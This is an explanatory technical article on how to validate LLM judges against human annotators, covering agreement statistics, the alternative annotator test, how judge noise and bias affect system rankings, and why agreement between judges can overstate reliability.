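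Let ρ_f be the share of Dana's items on which the model does at least as well as Dana, and ρ_h the share on which Dana does at least as well as the model. The hypotheses are

H₀: ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

H₁: ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost and effort that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test decides whether to reject H₀. They repeat the test with each person set aside in turn and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate ω is the share of people for whom they reject H₀, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

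Suppose that on 100 items Dana is closer to the others 18 times, the model is closer 12 times, and they do equally well 70 times. Then ρ_h is 0.88 and ρ_f is 0.82, a difference of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.055. If Dana is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.006, and the model beats Dana. If Dana is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23, and the model doesn't beat her. A model can therefore win against someone who was closer to the others more often than it was, because winning means only that the model is not worse by more than the allowance. The allowance is largest for experts, whose labels cost the most.

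Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. Two could not process images, so only four were tested on the two image tasks. The table gives results for prompts without examples. κ is Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and r is the average Pearson correlation between annotators.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Agreement between people | Models that passed |
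|---|---|---|---|
| WAX, relations between words | 8 crowd workers | 33%, κ 0.26 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen, emotional support | 4 experts | 69%, κ 0.53 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench, chatbot preferences | 3 experts | 66%, κ 0.49 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing, climate articles | 4 skilled | 79%, κ 0.57 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A, sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86%, κ 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval, quality of summaries | 3 experts | r 0.74 | 0 of 6 |
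| 10K Prompts, quality of prompts | 13 skilled | r 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S, stars in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | r 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion, features of skin images | 6 skilled | r 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram, descriptions of tangrams | 50 crowd workers | text similarity 0.28 | 1 of 4 |

That makes 25 passes in 56 attempts. Two models also passed on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples. MT-Bench, which helped establish LLM judges, was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompting method.

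I wouldn't make too much of that failure. The MT-Bench sample had 120 items with an average of 2.05 annotators each, so setting one person aside usually left a single person as the standard. Calderon and colleagues advise against using only two annotators because that leaves no consensus to compare with. The sample was also small for a test that needs a clear result against two of three people.

The SummEval results show that a judge can pass the test for factual consistency without telling good summaries from bad ones. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score. Most of the models gave it about 30% of the time and failed. Mistral 7B gave it about as often as the experts and passed, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. A program that always gave the top score would also pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items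 with rare labels, which would penalize such a program for missing the bad summaries.

The result also depends heavily on ε. Across four of the models, almost every model failed almost everywhere with ε below 0.05 and passed almost everywhere with ε above 0.3. The recommended values lie in the middle of that range. To interpret a pass, a reader needs to know ε and ideally the average of ρ_f over all annotators, which doesn't depend on ε. A pass for a whole dataset can also hide differences within it. In the skin images, every model passed on features of colour, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with features of shape, such as an irregular border.

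### Newer judges and shifting groups of annotators

The alternative annotator test needs the same group of people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of the test's inventors, devised a version without this requirement. They repeatedly resample the items, draw three human labels for each, and calculate α. They then replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate α again. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, α falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people have an α of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so α must fall by less than 0.04.

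They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. The two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17, about the same as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

The table shows six of the text datasets and the best model on each under step-by-step prompting. The last column is a rough estimate. Three labels make three pairs, and replacing one label affects two of them, so the change in α indicates how well the model agrees with a single person.

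| Dataset | α, three people | α, two people and the best model | Implied agreement of the model with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Scruples, moral judgments | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MultiPref, chatbot preferences | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

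The best model agreed with people about equally well on Loneliness and Scruples. Its agreement with people was higher than their agreement with each other on Scruples, but about half as high on Loneliness. No model passed on Loneliness or Persuasion with any prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall record, but on Persuasion it brought α down to 0.06, which implies that it agreed with people no better than chance. The task mattered more than the choice of model or prompt. According to Han and colleagues, JUDGE-BENCH, an earlier suite of 20 datasets, also found large variation across models, tasks and types of data, and recommended validating a judge separately for each use.

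When people barely agree, passing the test means little, because a judge that answers at random can pass too. Such a judge leaves only one pair of raters in three agreeing beyond chance, so α falls by about two thirds. If α starts at 0.10, it falls by 0.07, which is within the permitted 0.09. If it starts at 0.20, it falls by 0.13, which exceeds the permitted 0.08. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random judges started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. By that standard, the preference votes on generated images, video and speech are unsuitable.

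A model can also pass when compared with all raters together but fail when compared with a particular demographic group. DICES-350 contains ratings of how safe conversations are, along with the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled the raters. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three all failed among Latinx raters.

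### What "human-like" means in Judge's Verdict

Han and colleagues compared 54 models with their three annotators in two steps. The first was a filter that kept models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models got through. Because correlation ignores constant harshness, the second step used κ. Han and colleagues took each model's average κ with the three people and converted it to a z-score:

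z = (κ_model − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human is the average κ between the people and σ_human is the standard deviation of their κ values. A model with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". There were 23 human-like models and 4 super-consistent ones, led by Mixtral 8x22B with a κ of 0.813.

A "human-like" model agrees with people about as much as they agree with each other, but it may make different mistakes or reason differently. The category is also narrow and rather fragile. The standard deviation is calculated from only three pairs of people and, judging by the published scores, is around 0.025 for most of the models near the boundary. Qwen2.5 32B counts as human-like with a κ of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B fails with 0.754, apparently because Han and colleagues recalculated the human baseline for each model.

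The published z-scores also don't match what the formula gives with the stated human average of 0.801. A model with a κ of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, so the zero point must be near 0.78. With an average of 0.801 and a standard deviation of 0.025, about 13 models would be human-like and none would be super-consistent. I would rely on the κ values and ignore the categories.

The second step added less than the design suggests, because the 27 models that passed it were also the 27 with the highest correlations. Raising the first cutoff from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models. Consistently harsh scoring was probably less of a problem here than in marking student projects, because the judges had a reference answer and only a few possible scores.

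### When the judge is right and the people are wrong

GPT-5-chat had a κ of 0.72 in Judge's Verdict, slightly below the 0.73 of Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. A strong model may disagree with the annotators because it notices things they miss, and this would lower its score on a test of agreement.

Random human mistakes can't support that objection. If people make mistakes independently, the formula for noisy votes implies that a judge more accurate than a person will agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In the earlier example, the perfect judge agreed with a person 80% of the time, while two people agreed 68% of the time. Better judgment would then produce unusually high agreement, which is one explanation Han and colleagues give for their super-consistent models. Their other explanation is that these models follow the majority view and miss subtleties over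 which people reasonably differ.

The objection holds only if people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 20 of 100 items a fluent but false answer misleads nine people in ten, and that on the other 80 items nine in ten are right. Two people still agree 82% of the time. A perfect judge agrees with a single person on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items, while a judge that always gives the majority's answer, even when it is wrong, agrees on 90%. Ranking the two judges by their agreement with these people would therefore put the worse judge first.

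Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their alternative annotator test always gives the majority label, or the average score when the labels are numbers. This ideal is sensible for preferences, where there is nothing to measure beyond what people prefer, but it can be wrong for facts, because the majority may be mistaken.

Omar and colleagues could check their version of the test against the correct labels in CIFAR-10H. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test identifies accurate judges when people are mostly right, but weaker evidence for long, persuasive answers, where the same error may mislead many people. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect mistakes that the model and the annotators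 share.

The obvious remedy is a better reference. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test for benchmarks with one trusted expert, where the model and non-experts compete to match the expert's labels. When correct answers exist, they use those instead of the expert's labels and set ε to zero, since the aim is then to show that the model is better. For GPT-5-chat, somebody would have to check who was right on the answers where it differed from the annotators.

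### Agreement by kind of task

The table lists κ values for judges that apply explicit criteria. The figures on scientific laws come from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the medical figures come from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. A dash means that the review's summary gives no figure for agreement between the human experts.

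| Task | Judge | κ, judge and people | κ, between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a reference | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Comparing answers with a reference | GPT-5-chat | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Scientific validity of a proposed law | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Recovery of a hidden law (weighted κ) | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Match with a published formula | GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
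| Quality of medical images | GPT-4o | 0.88 | – |
| Longevity recommendations | GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | – |
| Validating medical concepts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | – |
| Validating perturbed medical concepts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | – |
| Health education dialogues and discharge summaries | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | – |

For the scientific laws, five experts independently labelled 135 items for each kind of score, without seeing the judge's label or which model had written the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues sampled evenly across nine models and the judge's score levels so that common, easy cases wouldn't dominate. Because each κ falls within the range for pairs of experts, they conclude that the judges are reliable.

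That comparison favours the judges, because they were compared with the majority label of all five experts, while the human range comes from pairs of individuals. In the table of noisy votes, this difference alone raised raw agreement by 9 points for a judge no better than a person. On scientific validity, the judge only reached the bottom of the human range even with this advantage, so it was probably somewhat less reliable than a typical expert. The result is more reassuring for the recovery of hidden laws, where the judge gave exactly the experts' score on only 67% of items but was within one level on the five-level scale on 98.5%.

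Across ten medical studies that reported κ, the median was 0.78. Agreement tended to be higher on narrow questions. Judges matched experts on 89% of 13,290 factual statements in hospital records, but on only 73% of ratings of mental-health counselling. Experts may also agree less with each other about counselling, and without figures for that agreement, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from judges being worse at assessing it.

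Measured agreement can depend heavily on how the human reference is defined. In one study in the healthcare review, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy because when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches at least one of them.

The most worrying medical result is that Claude Opus 4.6's κ fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers perturbed the concepts it had to validate. Testing this judge only on ordinary concepts would have shown good agreement and would not have revealed that it was unreliable on altered ones. The drop may exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because κ can also fall when the mix of labels changes. Still, a validator is there to catch errors, and a sample with few errors is a poor test of whether it can.

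The choice of items can also hide a judge's failures. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Its rubric forbids behaviors such as flattering users, claiming to have a body or hobbies, and offering a replacement for human relationships. Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether a reply breaks a rule, and the researchers compared its judgments with people's. But Claude also helped build the benchmark. A query is tested against a rule only if Claude found that at least one of three older models broke that rule when answering it. If Claude consistently overlooks some subtle form of flattery, queries that provoke only that form never enter the benchmark, so human labels on the finished set can't reveal the gap. To find it, people would have to label a random sample of conversations from before Claude's filtering.

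## From single verdicts to rankings: when a judge's errors cancel

A judge can be wrong about many answers and still rank the systems correctly, because rankings depend on totals and mistakes in a system's favour can offset mistakes against it. Whether they offset each other depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across the systems, which item-level agreement doesn't measure.

### Noise shrinks a lead, bias can reverse it

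Suppose system A truly gives the better answer on a share w of the questions, and B on the rest. A judge picks the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever system deserved to win. A then gets credit for the wins that the judge recognizes, plus the losses that it mistakes for wins:

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e)w.

With w = 0.55 and e = 0.25, A's observed share is 0.525. A still leads, but its margin over an even split halves from 5 points to 2.5. In general, this kind of error, called judge noise, multiplies the margin by 1 − 2e, so the order stays the same as long as e is below one half.

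A smaller margin takes more comparisons to detect. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, and a margin of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level. A 5-point margin therefore needs about 385 comparisons and a 2.5-point margin about 1,540. Both numbers roughly double for an 80% chance of a significant result. Random errors at a rate e multiply the number needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 when e is 10%, 4 when it is 25% and 25 when it is 40%. LLM verdicts are cheap enough that a benchmark can often collect enough of them, if it has enough different questions.

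Judge bias is harder to deal with. Suppose the judge gives B 30% of the comparisons A should win, but gives A only 20% of those B should win. A's observed share is then 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.475, so B appears to be better, although the judge's overall accuracy has barely changed, from 75% to 74.5%. In general, if the error rates are e + d on A's wins and e − d on B's, A's observed share is exactly d lower than if both rates were e. More questions make the wrong result look more certain, and after 10,000 comparisons B's false lead would be five standard errors.

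The order is correct only if (1 − 2e)(w − ½) is greater than d. In this example, A would have to win more than 60% of comparisons to stay ahead. The same bias can therefore reverse the order when A's lead is small but not when it is large.

A more accurate judge can produce a worse ranking. If a judge is right on 90 questions in 100 but all ten mistakes go against A, A's 55 wins become 45 and A falls behind. The judge that was wrong on a quarter of the questions kept A ahead because its errors didn't favour either system.

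### How real judges distribute their errors

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 judge configurations on 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. Eight were reward models, trained to give each answer a single quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways: to score the answer from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", to say yes or no to whether the answer was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and to compare the answer with one from an older GPT-4. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one calculated from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

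The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83, and the tenth-best reached 0.78. The two rankings shared 59 systems, or 1,711 pairs, so a τ of 0.83 means that about 145 pairs were in the wrong order. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best prompt format and aggregation method for each model. The prompt format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Averaged over the language models, τ was 0.75 for scores from 0 to 100 and 0.68 for yes-or-no probabilities.

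Gera and colleagues measured two traits behind these results. One is decisiveness, which describes how a judge's win rates for pairs of systems compare with the voters'. If voters prefer one system in a share x of comparisons, the fitted win rate under the judge is F(x; α), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both shape parameters equal to α. An α of 1 reproduces the voters' win rates, and a larger α pushes them towards 0 or 1. With α = 2, which roughly describes Llama 3.1 405B, F(x) is 3x² − 2x³, so an 80% win rate becomes about 90%.

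Voters' errors may explain this, because they shrink a lead just as a judge's errors do in the derivation. If one system is truly better on 95% of questions, voters who err 20% of the time will give it 77% of the wins, while a judge that errs 5% of the time will give it 90.5%. Alternatively, judges may recognize strong systems by features such as style and favour them even when their answers are no better. Gera and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. In either case, the size of a lead under an LLM judge is a poor estimate of the lead among people.

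The other trait is system-specific bias. For each system, this is the win rate the judge gives it minus the win rate voters give it, averaged over opponents, after adjusting the voters' figure for the judge's decisiveness. The standard deviation of this bias across systems, δ, shows how unevenly a judge treats them. Judges with a higher δ ranked systems less accurately (r = −0.56), as the derivation predicts, while more decisive judges ranked them more accurately (r = 0.55). The two traits were almost unrelated.

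Most judges shared some biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, and voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, while its median rank among judges was 38. Part of this may not be bias, because the voters wrote their own prompts and saw different answers from the ones the judges scored. Athene-70B may have been better on Arena-Hard's prompts. A judge may also treat models unevenly because it prefers those from its own maker.

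*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) gives a more direct example from search engines. It compares "oracle" rankers, which order documents using known relevance labels, with rankers that use language models. Human judgments placed a group of oracle rankers above all the LLM-based ones, but LLM judges placed the same group below all of them.

### High correlations from easy comparisons

Even a crude judge can rank systems well if the systems differ enough in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models and two simple programs mark nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions. One program marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer word for word. Its agreement with people was only 0.64 on Scott's π, a statistic similar to κ, against the high 0.80s for the best language models. Yet its ranking of the systems had a Spearman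 correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

Spearman's ρ is a rank correlation based on how far each system moves:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The program probably did well because it was strict with every system. But the nine systems also ranged from a small Llama 2 model to GPT-4 Turbo, and their order was easier to find than the order of nine similar systems would have been.

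The effect of an easy field can be calculated. Suppose a set of systems falls into tiers of three, and a judge always recognizes the better tier but guesses at random within each one. It has no ability to separate similar systems. Its average correlations with the true ranking would still be high:

| Systems | Pairs | Pairs within a tier | Average τ | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
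| 9 | 36 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 153 | 18 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

Adding more tiers raises both correlations without improving the judge on difficult comparisons. A ρ above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a judge can identify the better of two similar models. In small sets, a few pairs can also change the result considerably. With nine systems, each misordered pair lowers τ by 0.056, so the values of 0.889 and 0.667 that two groups of judges reached in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) differ by only four pairs.

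### When the systems are close

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on 18 systems, using prompts from two benchmarks. The table gives the correlation (ρ) between the Chatbot Arena ranking and the rankings from seven of the judges. Each judge's ranking comes from its pairwise verdicts, combined using the Bradley–Terry model.

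| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5 72B, the best judge in JuStRank, did much worse than the top judges here, especially on AlpacaEval. It used verbal labels in JuStRank but compared pairs of answers here, so ranking ability measured with one set of prompts and one format may not carry over to another.

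Gao and colleagues then recalculated τ using only pairs of systems whose Arena ratings were close. They left out pairs with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the votes still separated the systems in each remaining pair. For almost every judge, τ fell sharply as the gap narrowed. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, it fell by 0.25 for pairs up to about 40 rating points apart, which means an additional one in eight pairs was in the wrong order. On the Arena's scale, a 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, close to the 55% in the derivation.

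In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found an even steeper fall when they selected pairs by the gap in the benchmark's own scores. They chose gaps similar to the improvements reported in recent papers, about 2 points for the benchmarks below. The figures given are each benchmark's τ with the Arena ranking. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

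| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A τ of 0.20 means that the benchmark orders about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge accounts for only part of this. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a 2-point gap could easily come from the choice of prompts. Xu and colleagues also kept pairs that voters could not separate, which Gao and colleagues excluded. Whatever the cause, the high correlation that validated the benchmark gives a developer little reason to trust a 2-point improvement.

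Choosing a judge by its item-level accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues ranked the 12 judges by how often they matched human preferences in the AlpacaFarm dataset, and again by how well they ranked the systems in it. The two orders differed substantially, although the prompts, systems and human labels were the same.

### Which mistakes damage a ranking

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, suggest that this mismatch arises because item-level agreement counts every mistake equally, while mistakes between items of very different quality distort a ranking more. Suppose five texts have the true order A, B, C, D, E, and two judges compare all ten pairs. Each judge gets six pairs right, but one reverses the four pairs of neighbours and the other reverses A–C, A–D, A–E and B–E.

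| Text | True wins | Wins if neighbours are reversed | Wins if distant pairs are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first judge creates two ties but doesn't put any text above a better one. The second puts the best text last. Mistakes on neighbouring pairs tend to cancel, because a text in the middle loses to a weaker neighbour but beats a stronger one. Mistakes on distant pairs always take wins from strong texts and give them to weak ones.

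In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict between texts i and j changes the log-likelihood of the data by |θᵢ − θⱼ|, where θᵢ is the logarithm of text i's strength. The change is close to zero for texts of nearly equal strength, where the model gives each result a probability of about one half, and large for texts of very unequal strength, where a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake.

In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave every judge exactly 60% agreement with human verdicts and varied only which pairs of texts they disagreed on. The correlation between the judges' rankings and the true ranking dropped sharply as the disagreements moved to texts further apart in the true ranking. The drop was smaller when agreement was higher, because all the judges ranked the texts well.

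They also had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with every pair shown in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after the swap only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Their rankings were almost equally close to the human one, with ρ of 0.68 and 0.69. Over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranking accuracy had the following correlations with consistency:

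| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Closest quarter | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Most distant quarter | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Twelve points from only six models can't rule out a moderate relationship for the other pairs. The items were also individual texts of widely varying quality. On a leaderboard of the strongest models, the most important comparison is often between the top two, which may be very close. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more in such cases. A judge could be accurate on distant pairs, the property they prefer, and still be useless for choosing between the two leaders.

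They recommend assessing a judge mainly by how well it recovers human rankings. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that this can give false reassurance, and recommends also checking agreement on individual labels, partly to protect future systems. A rank correlation validates a judge only on the systems compared, and a new kind of system may provoke errors that the old ones didn't. The derivation suggests combining the two approaches by measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system. A large difference between systems would reveal a bias that an overall agreement figure hides.

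### Ranking without human labels

A new benchmark often has no human ranking to check the judge's against. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked whether a judge's scores alone can determine the true ranking, given unlimited questions.

When a judge gives one of two scores, such as pass or fail, its errors don't change the order of the systems if its error rates are the same for every system and it passes good answers more often than bad ones. The errors multiply every gap between systems by the same factor, Youden's J, so we can recover the order without knowing the error rates. If a judge has different error rates only when marking its own answers, we can still recover the order with at least two judges and four systems.

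This result can fail when answers are graded on three levels, even if the judge treats every system alike. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two systems as failing, partly correct or fully correct, and a partly correct answer earns half credit.

| | Fail | Partial | Full | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as marked | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| B, as marked | 40 | 15 | 45 | 52.5% |
| A, if the judge fails a quarter of partly correct answers | 0 | 80 | 20 | 60% |
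| B, if the judge fails a quarter of partly correct answers | 35 | 20 | 45 | 55% |

B is better if the marks are accurate. But if the judge fails one in four partly correct answers, A is better, because it has more of those answers and loses more credit to the error. Both possibilities fit the marks exactly, and more questions with the same proportions would not show which is true. When answers can only pass or fail, each system has a single share of passing answers, so errors common to all systems only shift or compress the scores. A third level makes the effect of the same error depend on each system's mix of answers.

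The theorem shows that such cases exist, but a ranking with three levels can still be reliable. A system with mostly full marks will normally be better than one with mostly failing marks under any reasonable judge. Vossler and colleagues therefore tested how much particular rankings changed as they let the judges' error rates vary more and more between systems. The correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95 for the science questions of GPQA, the summaries of SummEval and the conversations of MT-Bench. It fell to 0.86 for Omni-MATH, which gives partial credit. It fell furthest, to 0.77, for MMLU-Pro, which marks answers only as right or wrong, so using two levels did little to keep the ranking stable once error rates could differ between systems.

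Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. A bootstrap, for example, resamples the questions, so it measures only how much the ranking depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Vossler and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a Bayesian method that also allows for unknown and uneven judge errors. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained a system's true rank.

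| Benchmark | Bootstrap | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

For the first three benchmarks, the researchers deliberately chose imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so stronger judges would probably do better. For Omni-MATH, the "true" ranks came from an LLM judge with access to reference solutions. The Bayesian method did better mainly because its intervals were wider, which reflected the uncertainty more accurately. It did little to correct the order, changing the correlation with the true ranking by less than 0.06 on every benchmark.

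## Agreement between judges, and how much a second judge adds

When a benchmark has few or no human labels, its makers often check one judge against another. In *Joules-to-GDP*, for example, three judges from different companies agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Such agreement adds less confidence the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

Judge–judge agreement is the share of items on which two judges return the same verdict. On a two-way choice, the judges agree when both are right, but also when both are wrong. If each has an error rate of e, they agree on a share

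1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

of the items, where φ is the correlation between their errors. To calculate φ, give each judge a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, and take the Pearson correlation of the two lists. A φ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means that the judges always err on the same items.

| Two judges | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement |
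|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 85% accurate, φ = 0 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 74.5% |
| Each 70% accurate, φ = 0.39 | 57% | 26% | 17% | 74.4% |

Both pairs of judges have the same level of agreement as *Joules-to-GDP* found. But when the judges in the first pair agree, they are wrong 3% of the time, compared with 23% for the second pair. We can't tell the pairs apart from their verdicts alone, so we need a reference, such as human labels, to show which verdicts are mistakes.

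### Do judges agree with each other more than people do?

Language model judges often agree with one another. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well language models preserve meaning when they translate an English sentence into another language and back. Three small judge models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) compared each result with the original and scored it from 1 to 5. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same results using the same instructions. Krippendorff's α was 0.82 among the judge models and 0.69 among the linguists.

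| Raters compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.83 |
| Two linguists | 0.71 |
| One judge and one linguist | 0.65 |
| Average of three judges and average of three linguists | 0.78 |

The choice of items probably explains part of the judges' lead. The researchers sampled equal numbers of items from four bands of the judges' own scores, which spreads out those scores and so raises the correlation between judges. On the full benchmark, the judges' α was 0.77.

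Burkert and colleagues consider the panel a reliable stand-in for human consensus, partly because its correlation of 0.78 with the linguists' average is at least as high as the 0.71 between two individual linguists. But averaging three people's scores reduces individual noise, so the fairer comparison is the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of three linguists. If every pair of linguists correlates at 0.71, that would be 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88.

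By a similar calculation from the first three correlations in the table, one judge should correlate with the linguists' average at about 0.72 and three judges at about 0.77, close to the 0.78 observed. An unlimited number of similar judges would reach only 0.79. Adding two linguists to the comparison therefore raised the correlation more than adding two judges did.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share. On average, these three gave scores 0.21 points lower than the linguists did. Burkert and colleagues point out that a constant offset doesn't change the ranking of models, but this one varied by language. The judges were 0.29 points stricter than the linguists for widely used languages such as German, and no stricter for rarely written ones such as Dzongkha. If that holds across the benchmark, the panel understates the gap between the two groups of languages by about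 0.3 points.

LLM judges and people differed more in a Brazilian study of legal search. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court to grade the relevance of documents to 46 search queries on a scale from 0 to 2. Three language models, each with two prompts, graded the same 812 query-document pairs. Weighted κ was 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors and 0.63 to 0.91 between LLM graders, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between an auditor and an LLM grader. The 0.91 is the agreement between GPT-5 mini's grades under its two prompts, not between different models.

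All six LLM graders were more lenient than the auditors. The auditors marked between 57% and 67% of their documents irrelevant, and the LLM graders between 26% and 52%. GPT-5 mini agreed with the auditors on only about half of the 360 pairs that they unanimously called irrelevant. The six graders scored 0.08 to 0.52 points above the auditors' average, so averaging their scores would still give a result 0.36 points too high.

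The leniency had a limited effect on the ranking of 15 search systems, presumably because it helped all of them. Kendall's τ with the auditors' combined ranking was between 0.81 and 0.94 on two measures that reward a system for placing relevant documents near the top, and lower, between 0.77 and 0.87, on measures that only count the relevant documents in the first ten results. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of one keyword method, so the study covers fewer than 15 kinds of system.

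Judges can also agree with each other and still be stricter than human experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed so closely on the quality of diagnoses that the median of their scores had no clear advantage over the mean. But the three models as a panel were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts, and the researchers used 300 expert scores to calibrate them.

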